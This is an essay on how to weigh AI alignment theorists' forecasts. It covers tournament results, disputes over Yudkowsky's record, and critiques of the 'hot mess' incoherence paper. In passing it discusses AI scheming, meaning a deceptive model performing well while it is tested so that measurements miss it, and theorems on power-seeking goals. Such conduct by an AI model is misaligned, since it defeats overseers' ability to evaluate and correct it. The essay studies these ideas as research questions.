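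### Thirty-eight answers

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about whether humanity would survive until 2100. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

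By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results that came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
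| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

(Christiano's 8% in his bet with Yudkowsky was close to the experts' figure for the Olympiad.)

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts were closer. The four results aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would raise all four at once. If they were independent, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour would be about 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or 65. If they all had a single cause, the ratio would be closer to the 2 to 4 that each result gives separately.

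The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant.

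Participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median didn't beat the trend formula either. A theorist who has forecast better than their colleagues may therefore have done no better than someone who simply extended current trends.

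### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither people who worry about these risks nor people who don't can cite the tournament as proof that their judgement is better.

Forecasting skill could still be linked to beliefs about extinction. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.15. The 38 questions also measure skill imperfectly. If people's scores correlated only 0.5 with their real skill, a real correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about extinction would appear, on average, as 0.15.

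Many of the questions also concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is partly why the simple formulas did so well. People could score well on such questions by expecting little to change, whatever they understood about AI. Someone who forecasts the price of hydrogen well needn't know much about how training shapes a model's goals. All the forecasts came from one group over five months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

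The published account of the tournament suggests another reason for the missing correlation. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. Two people who disagree about 2100 can therefore make the same short-run forecasts, and they will get the same score whichever is right about 2100.

Karger and colleagues think people may look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they won't soon face an embarrassing score. That would explain the pattern, but so would sincere belief in a theory, such as Yudkowsky's, in which the danger appears late. A larger tournament with the same kind of question wouldn't show which explanation is right.

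### How many forecasts are enough?

In the Olympiad bet, one forecaster gave the event a 16% chance and the other gave it 8%, so the result could at most double a reader's trust in one man relative to the other.

To choose correctly with a given level of confidence, whichever of them is right, the reader needs roughly

n = z² × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

independent questions. Here p and q are the two probabilities, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.16 and q = 0.08,

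n = 2.71 × (0.367 + 0.271)² / 0.0064 ≈ 170

The reader should then expect about 27 events if the first forecaster is right and 14 if the second is. For 80% confidence, z is 0.84 and about 45 questions are enough. The tournament produced 38 answers in nearly three years, so 170 answers would take more than a decade at that rate, and longer still if the questions share a cause.

The number of experiments needed to tell two theorists apart falls quickly as their forecasts move apart. In the earlier example of a model that might take another user's computing power, one theorist said 60% and the other 20%. About 15 independent experiments on which they disagreed that much would separate them with 95% confidence. Theorists who want a useful record should therefore look for questions on which they disagree strongly, because their scores on a long list of questions on which they nearly agree will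 mostly reflect luck.

A sizeable gap between forecasters' scores can still be due to luck. Wilson reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters led the best bots by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024, which was statistically significant, and by 8.9 points in the fourth, which wasn't.

AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions, so they could quickly collect a large enough sample. But skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers need to learn how AI systems' success on traditional questions declines on other kinds. He includes conditional forecasts among these, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Anyone who states a crux is also making a conditional forecast.

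### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that no record could show whose probability of extinction to trust. They described three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but AI has never caused an extinction, and they thought the proposed comparisons, such as the industrial revolution, were uninformative about losing control of a superintelligence. A physicist can use thousands of small asteroid impacts and a reliable theory to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third way is to point to a forecaster's good record.

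Three reasons have been given why a theorist's record of past forecasts doesn't help in judging their claims about AI alignment. First, the subjects of the past forecasts may be too different. You wouldn't believe someone who said aliens would land within a year just because they had predicted elections very accurately. Second, forecasts about 2100 take too long to resolve. Third, a person who exaggerates tiny risks can keep an excellent record, because tiny risks make up so little of it.

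Narayanan and Kapoor illustrated the last point with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about separate sets of events. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. This error affects only one question in a hundred, and only slightly, so its effect on G's score is hard to distinguish from luck on the other 99. They calculated that it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that F has the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They called such exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

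That is true of an ordinary record, but an evaluator who suspects exaggeration can test for it by asking both people about the same rare events. Suppose one says 1% each time and the other says one in a million. If 300 independent events all fail to happen, the first person gave that result a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the second gave it nearly 100%. The likelihood ratio is about 20 in favour of the second person. Evaluators can therefore find out who exaggerates the probability of rare events in general, but they still can't show that someone who is accurate about earthquakes or bank failures is also accurate about superintelligence. This part of the objection is much harder to answer.

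Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that scoring rules lead forecasters to give higher estimates. The logarithmic rule penalizes a wrong 0% so severely that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has a reason to report the higher end. But reporting the higher end may be honest. If you think a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, your credence is the average, about 0.5%, which also gives you the best expected score.

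They said that if people trusted anyone's estimates, it should be the superforecasters' over the AI experts', because forecasting experts had done better than specialists in earlier research. The tournament's results have since given this advice little support, at least for AI. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on the four AI results.

One reader pointed out that the essay had called limits on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this, arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. But that argument is about who should have to justify a policy, not how large the risk is. In another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus argued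 that probabilities let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress.

The two sides mostly agree on that narrower point, since Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably predict others well. They worried more about what the milestones mean. In 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought the definition was too weak to matter for policy.

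### Newer records on AI progress

Forecasters in other contests also expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI scores on tests such as MATH, and the superforecasters were further off. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low.

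In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded forecasts of the previous 18 months, including his own. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

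The median forecasts in a public survey were about right on two AI tests, fairly close on two others, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the same forecasters underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue but overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

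Superforecasters have also been catching up. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the same panel's answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040, superforecasters moved up by 0.39 points and experts by 0.20. Superforecasters now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, two years earlier than experts do. Both groups expected the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. Yet within weeks, before the survey closed in May, a new model had reached three hours and six minutes.

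These misses should make readers doubt any theory that relies on AI advancing slowly. In the study that followed the tournament, much of the disagreement about AI risk was about timing, so the superforecasters' errors weaken one reason for their low estimates. But they are much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will have dangerous goals.

According to Todd, the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic about the pace of AI progress, which has been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The company heads are confident enough to build systems that *AI 2027* warns might end in disaster. Both predicted the pace well, so their records on pace don't show which view of the danger is right.

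More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by a factor of 9. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1.

### Counting hits and misses afterwards

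Most theorists have never entered a forecasting tournament, so admirers and critics assemble a record from old essays. Suppose someone makes 20 independent claims, each with a 30% chance of coming true. The chance that at least three do is about 96%, so an admirer can nearly always list three successes, and a critic can list three failures even more easily. Readers can learn little from either list unless they know which claims it omits.

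In 2022 several people argued about Yudkowsky's forecasting record. He had mocked forecasters on Metaculus for taking so long to predict that powerful AI would come soon. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a forecaster who posts as Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had never submitted forecasts there himself. Jotto999 argued that a real record consists of forecasts registered in advance, with probabilities, that are clear enough for people to agree on the outcome and numerous enough to rule out luck. A pundit who always warns of a recession but never gives a date can claim to have predicted every crash. Yudkowsky had explained that he considered it harmful to name particular years and feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions.

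Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, partly defended Yudkowsky. He agreed that Yudkowsky had hardly any formal record, but said that Yudkowsky hadn't claimed to have one, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought the Metaculus forecasters deserved Yudkowsky's mockery. They had brought their dates forward sharply after Google DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could both chat and play games, although it only combined methods that were already public. One of those forecasters answered that the main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build such a system. Once Gato removed that doubt, the forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026. So a late change in a forecast can come from the wording of the question, even if it looks like poor judgement about AI.

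Yudkowsky also said he had done better than Hanson in their 2008 debate about self-improving AI. Some evidence supported this. Hanson had expected AI to make use of CYC, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing, and language models proved him wrong. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had done better on some questions, including how soon AI would matter. But Yudkowsky had also imagined a small team with a new insight quickly taking over the world, and Christiano thought this looked even less likely now that leading projects cost billions of dollars.

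Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that small teams could still make the decisive advances, since OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2. Ten months later a reader counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had become less confident in it over the previous year. He could concede this because his claim about team sizes was fairly definite. The reader who had raised the CYC example noted that, for most of the debate, arguing afterwards that events surprised your side less is almost as easy as arguing for your view was to begin with.

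Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) made the most detailed criticism. It pointed out that in 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would kill everyone by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel added several later claims that hadn't resolved but that he thought overconfident. He called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He still concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI for a long time.

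After a long discussion, Garfinkel said he had first meant to present the examples as the main predictions behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, then realized that he couldn't defend this and that the sample might well be biased. He said he would now either argue properly for his conclusion about deference or drop it, and might remove one of the examples. He stood by the charge of overconfidence, and thought the nanotechnology forecast was especially relevant because it so closely resembled what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

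Ngo, who had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions in 2021, objected to the method. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who develops new ideas. He also thought the only reason critics couldn't write a similar post about most other people was that those people had never made big claims. He recommended correcting for the overconfidence and still taking the ideas very seriously. Garfinkel answered that having original ideas is different from assigning reliable probabilities. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that COVID leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did.

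Both are right, because readers use a theorist's record for two purposes. A researcher deciding which arguments to study can forgive many wrong dates, but a funder dividing money between AI and pandemics needs the probability itself. As another commenter calculated, if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would have killed everyone matters in only one world in 10,000. If the probability is below 50%, preventing the pandemic matters in more than half of worlds.

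Ngo's complaint about silence also has a partial remedy. An evaluator can choose the questions in advance, ask every theorist to answer them, and enter a simple forecast, such as a continuation of the current trend, for anyone who declines. Those who decline would then get the trend's score, which was hard to beat in 2022, and no credit for avoiding mistakes. A bold forecast would lower a theorist's score if it was wrong, but if it was right, it could show that the theorist knew something the trend didn't reflect.

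## How pressure for testable predictions can distort the research

Theorists who know that others will score their forecasts may change what they study, how they define it and how honestly they report their views. Some of these changes make the research worse. Theorists who refuse to make forecasts avoid these problems but run other risks.

### Answering an easier question

Two people who disagree about alignment usually disagree about something vague, such as whether training will give an AI the goals its developers intended. To write a forecast, they need an event that a third person can judge. Test scores are the easiest to find because someone else has already defined the test and will publish the results. A dispute about AI systems' goals can therefore turn into one about their test scores. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, wanted to bet on how suddenly AI would overtake humanity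 but ended up betting on AI's performance in a school mathematics contest. Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how well common questions about AI progress work as cruxes and found them weak.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. Adam Shimi's example is a person who puts on running shoes only to go running. You can tell how much they run by counting how often they put the shoes on. But if they try to raise the count, they will spend their time putting the shoes on and taking them off. Likewise, a theorist who wants a long list of resolved forecasts can produce one without learning anything about alignment.

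Theorists often choose to forecast test scores to avoid arguments about the outcome, but the scores may have little bearing on the claim that prompted the forecast. One sign of this is that nobody goes back to the claim when the question resolves. Theorists can guard against this by accepting messier questions, because a relevant question can be far more useful than an irrelevant one, even if its judge might get the answer wrong.

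Suppose one theory gives a certain test score a 90% chance and its rival gives it 85%. By the formula used earlier for telling two forecasters apart, a reader would need about 470 independent questions like this to choose correctly with 95% confidence. Now suppose the question is whether a model pursued an unintended goal. The theories say 60% and 20%, but the judge gets one case in five wrong. The chances of a "yes" verdict are then

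0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%

and about 44 questions are enough.

Forecasts of test scores still have some use, since they showed how many people had expected AI to advance too slowly.

### Work with nothing to forecast

A funder who rewards testable claims will receive more claims about models that already exist, because researchers can test those within a year. Claims about later systems may then get less attention, even if they matter more.

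Shimi compared alignment research to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet, so nobody can collect data on it or test a drug. Researchers who study similar diseases instead have to argue that the similarity holds. He thought people were too quick to assume that work is useful because it borrows the methods of science and engineering, and too quick to dismiss work that doesn't. As a result, he wrote, well-meaning machine learning researchers produce a lot of work that doesn't address alignment, and critics reject theoretical arguments for being strange without looking for the faulty step.

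He reported his impressions and gave no counts, so it isn't clear how much research gets crowded out. Roger's predictions about scheming are a small example. They led readers to argue mostly about legibility, which anyone could check, and they left out training on much longer tasks.

Shimi used an example from theoretical computer science to show what researchers can learn without experiments. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as planning a factory's production, is fast in practice but can take impractically long on some inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this difference by showing that the bad inputs are so rare that a small random change to one of them almost always makes it easy to solve.

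Shimi saw a similar pattern in the argument that capable AI will tend to seek power. Turner and colleagues had proved a theorem about simplified environments with certain symmetries. It shows that if you take any goal and swap around which outcomes it values, the best strategy for most of the resulting goals involves things like gathering resources and staying switched on. The exceptions are rare, like the bad inputs, and a small change is likely to turn one into a goal that favours seeking power.

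The theorem doesn't yield a forecast, but Shimi could still say how the larger argument might fail. Developers may have a way of choosing goals that reliably finds the rare harmless ones, or they may choose from a narrower range of goals in which harmless ones are common. A theorist can publish possibilities like these as cruxes, and critics can start work on them immediately. Funders who ask for commitments should accept cruxes as well as forecasts. They could also check whether the share of their grants going to work on present models rises after they start asking for commitments.

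But when theorists don't have to make forecasts, flaws in their claims can also more easily go unnoticed. Other computer scientists could check Spielman and Teng's proof line by line. Nobody can do this for the step from Turner's theorem to real training, and Shimi himself noted that the theorem doesn't cover how people choose goals for AI. If nobody presses theorists to say what would count against a vague theory, it can survive for decades before anyone notices that it rules nothing out.

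### What did the "hot mess" experiments measure?

To test an idea, researchers have to define it, possibly before anyone understands it well. A recent dispute over whether smarter AI is more "coherent" shows the problems this can cause.

Many arguments for AI catastrophe assume that a very capable AI would consistently pursue one wrong goal. In 2023 the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite, that more intelligent things tend to be more of a "hot mess", with behaviour that doesn't serve any single goal. His evidence was a survey in which one group ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities the first group thought smarter were the ones the second group thought less coherent. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he expected AI to cause harms more like industrial accidents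 than a takeover by a single misaligned system.

Sohl-Dickstein and others then looked for a way to measure this in AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had each model attempt the same question at least 30 times, and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers vary around that average. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose errors all come from variance has an incoherence of 1. On this view, the errors of an AI that pursues a wrong goal show up as bias, and those of a hot mess show up as variance.

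The team tested several reasoning models from mid-2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became, meaning that a larger share of the error came from variance. Errors were less incoherent in larger models on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The team took this to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

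A user called RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this definition has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. The programming tasks show the problem clearly. A program either passes an automatic check or fails it. If a model's programs pass a given check with probability a, the average squared error is 1 − a, which splits into a bias² of (1 − a)² and a variance of a(1 − a). Dividing the variance by the error gives

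incoherence = a(1 − a) / (1 − a) = a

On a single check, a model's incoherence equals its success rate. A model that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9. A model too weak to pass scores 0, as does one that fails on purpose every time. RobertM made the same point about the small networks, whose bias came from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

RobertM also imagined an AI with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would make few errors, and because nearly all of them would come from variance, its incoherence would be high. But it might be superhumanly competent, and RobertM didn't see why its incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he would much rather face this AI than one whose errors were mostly bias, because if this AI pursued a goal it hadn't been trained to pursue, that goal would vary from one copy or moment to another.

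RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about scheming. Sohl-Dickstein said that a deceptive AI would count as biased, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. That is true once the AI acts, but a scheming AI performs well while people are testing it. The errors they measure would then be ordinary mistakes, so RobertM is right that this method could miss the scheming.

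The measure also differs from the quantity that mattered in the original theory. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If so, an AI with ten times your ability that is half as coherent would still be five times as effective as you. Testing the theory would require knowing what fraction of an AI's *ability* works towards one end, but Hägele and colleagues measured a fraction of its *errors*.

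In the discussion, one of the paper's authors accepted part of the criticism, writing that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team hadn't studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within one attempt resemble each other. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR uses the word "incoherence", but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even this narrower quantity combines problems with different causes and remedies.

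A definition has probably come too early if people can accept every measurement and still disagree as much as before about the original claim. Researchers can limit the damage by giving the measured quantity a dull, exact name and keeping the contested word for the idea they still need to clarify. Two readers of RobertM's post discussed clarifying "coherence" by listing the properties people use the word for, finding out which ones occur together, and asking which ones grow as a system becomes more capable. One of them suggested "relative coherence" for how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could, and "absolute coherence" for how much the system can coordinate in total. As a company grows, its relative coherence may fall while its absolute coherence rises.

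Even so, the early definition did some good. Before the paper, the theory rested on answers to a survey whose questions mixed different ideas together. Critics could list the meanings of "coherence" more easily once they had an exact definition to attack. One defender of the paper also connected it to an established claim that as AI improves, its abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions will. Such an AI should fail consistently, because it would be competently pursuing the wrong thing, so inconsistent failures count slightly against the claim. The defender thought this was "extremely weak evidence" but welcomed having any way to study the question.

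### Experiments depend on concepts too

In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, Wentworth, who had proposed the prediction about bacteria, challenged the assumption that tests of predictions need no theory themselves. People who ask theorists for testable predictions sometimes make this assumption.

Wentworth wanted to know how long cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources said about 1 millisecond and others about 10. He thinks the shorter figure comes from measuring how quickly the chemical disappears from the gap between two cells, on the assumption that the cells have reabsorbed it. He believes most of it instead drifts out of the gap. A researcher who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is complicated. Finding the mistake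 requires asking whether the experimenters measured what they thought they were measuring.

Carlsmith agreed that science needs this kind of thinking, but said it wasn't what he meant by conceptual research. Once someone suggests that the chemical drifts away, biologists can test the idea. Wentworth answered that you can check an error someone points out, but you can't easily check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper has no conceptual errors. The same is true of a human reviewer's claim. Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, also warns that surveys and statistics depend on assumptions that researchers may never have examined.

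*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what one of that paper's experiments shows. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with more scattered answers. Hägele and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but more scattered. The critique suggests that many questions have only one or two answers that you can justify briefly and several that you can justify at length. The extra scatter would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Other researchers could repeat the experiment and get the same graph without finding out which explanation is right. To find out, they would need a different experiment, for example one with questions for which every answer takes equally long to justify.

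### Changing one's mind too slowly

A public forecast also gives its author a reputation to protect, which can make the author slow to report a change of mind. *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating* (Christiano, 2018) gives the example of Bob, who says in January that there is a 75% chance of a recession by the summer. By February he privately thinks it is 50%. If he says so, he admits that his first number was off, and he gets less credit if the recession comes after all. So he says 70%, and moves down a little more each month.

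An ordinary scoring rule penalizes Bob very little for this. If the true chance is 50%, his expected Brier score for saying 70% is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29, compared with 0.25 for saying 50%. He may well accept that penalty to look consistent. He could also avoid the problem by never giving a number.

Experiments suggest that people behave somewhat like Bob, and may do so unintentionally. *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018) found that people who had to write down a first estimate before receiving more information ended up with less accurate beliefs, and attributed this mostly to an inner wish to be consistent. In *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), consistent people were more skilled on average and others valued consistency, which gave everyone a reason to appear consistent. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) report a similar result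 from studies in which people estimated the calories in food with the help of other people's opinions. Those who couldn't form their own estimate first were more accurate but less confident. Christiano suspected that a wish for consistency had kept his number too low in the Olympiad bet.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) describes one in which people took a hard anagram test and said how well they expected to do, some before the test and others after it. Those who predicted beforehand were further from their actual results and changed their opinion of their own verbal ability more. The others had probably adjusted their reported expectations to fit their results. In a later experiment, when people judged the quality of a scientific study before learning its results, their earlier beliefs no longer affected how they rated the evidence,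 and they changed their minds more.

These findings may be compatible, because Falk and Zimmermann's participants had committed to an answer, while Ebersole's, in the later experiment, had committed to a judgement of the evidence. A theorist who publishes only "70%" has that number to defend, but one who also writes "I will go to 40% if the experiment fails" can look consistent by changing their mind. Nobody has tested this explanation on theorists, who have far more of their reputation at stake in their views than most people have in solving anagrams.

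Honest forecasts often creep in one direction, as in Carlsmith's example of the boat, so readers can't identify Bobs by this pattern alone. Christiano gives another example, in which an event, if it is coming, has a 1% chance each day of producing a visible sign. Someone who starts at 50% and sees no sign should be at about 33% after 70 days and 20% after 140. The forecast falls on most days, but its expected change is zero because a sign would raise it sharply.

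A fairer test therefore measures average changes over many questions. If a forecaster's estimates fall by another 5 points on average after an initial drop, the forecaster is updating too slowly. Few theorists have registered enough forecasts to be tested this way.

Christiano warned against simply disapproving of people who update slowly, because they might respond by not updating at all. A forecasting site can instead score each day's forecast, so that anyone who keeps an outdated forecast loses a little every day. A reader of *Dishonest updating* wanted forecasters to explain each change in public, so that others could give them credit for good reasoning as well as accuracy. Turner left his changing forecasts about language models public, which shows that a theorist can revise a number twice in a week without looking foolish.

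### Treating one result as a verdict

People who have waited months for a result are tempted to draw a large conclusion from it. Casper, for example, began to suspect "safety washing" after a company's paper fell short of his forecasts, though the probabilities he had assigned implied that such a shortfall was fairly likely.

*Update more slowly!* gives the example of a woman who claims to be psychic, takes out a coin, and correctly predicts heads three times in a row. Suppose you had thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that she was psychic and a 1% chance that the coin had two heads. A psychic would certainly succeed, and a lucky guesser would succeed one time in eight. If you compare only these two explanations, her success multiplies the odds of psychic powers over luck by eight, though they remain very low. But a two-headed coin would also be certain to land heads, and its probability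 rises from 1% to about 7.5%, so you should learn more about the coin than about psychic powers.

The hot mess team drew larger conclusions than their results allowed, as Sohl-Dickstein, who conceded the point about "coherence", also admitted. He apologized for the blog post that accompanied the paper, which he said the team had written much more hastily, even though more people would read it. In the first version, the results were "evidence" that AI failures may look like industrial accidents. In the revised version, Hägele and colleagues call them "a piece of evidence" and add the limitation that their method works only where there is a well-defined right answer. In the paper's abstract, they still infer that future AIs are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, which is a long way to extrapolate from exam questions and programming tasks. Sohl-Dickstein defends the inference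 by pointing out that trends measured in small models have often held in much larger ones, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. But those trends concerned how often models make errors, and inferring an absence of hidden goals from scattered errors needs a separate argument.

Before seeing a result, a theorist can write down how likely it would be if the theory were true, if its main rival were true, and if the test were flawed. If a flaw in the test would explain the result as well as the theory does, the theorist should examine the test before announcing anything. Readers should be suspicious of a write-up that goes straight from the result to the theory without saying what rival theories predicted.

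Several weak results can also add up to strong evidence. If ten independent experiments each favour a theory by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they favour it by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. A theorist who dismisses each result because it isn't decisive will miss their combined weight, which is a good reason to keep a record of small updates.

### An experiment nobody has run

No controlled study has compared conceptual research with and without commitments. The evidence for these distortions comes from individual cases, experiments on other kinds of judgement, and the impressions of people in the field, and the evidence that commitments help is no better.

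Researchers could run such a study fairly cheaply. They would pay alignment theorists to write two essays each on assigned questions, such as whether training tends to produce unintended goals. For one essay, chosen at random, the theorist would also have to register forecasts and state cruxes. For the other, they would spend the same amount of time listing weaknesses in their argument, so that extra thought alone couldn't explain any difference. Because the study would compare each theorist's two essays, about 34 theorists would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation 80% of the time, if the two essays' scores had a correlation of 0.5. If each theorist wrote only one essay, the study would need about 128 theorists.

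Judges from rival camps would read the essays with the forecasts, cruxes and lists of weaknesses removed. They would rate how well each essay answered the assigned question, look for unstated premises, and check whether the essay had switched to an easier meaning of a key term without saying so. Each essay would need several judges, who should discuss it before giving a final rating, because the safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed no more often than they would have by chance before they talked.

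To find out whether commitments make people stubborn, the organizers could hold back some unpublished experimental results and show them to the theorists a few months later. They would compare how far the theorists changed their minds on each question, and whether the changes brought their views closer to further results the theorists hadn't yet seen.

The organizers could test whether having to make forecasts affects the choice of topics by letting a second group choose their own questions. Half would learn before choosing that they had to make forecasts, and the other half would learn after choosing. If those who knew in advance chose more questions about present models, funders would have a reason to let theorists pick their topics first and ask for forecasts later.
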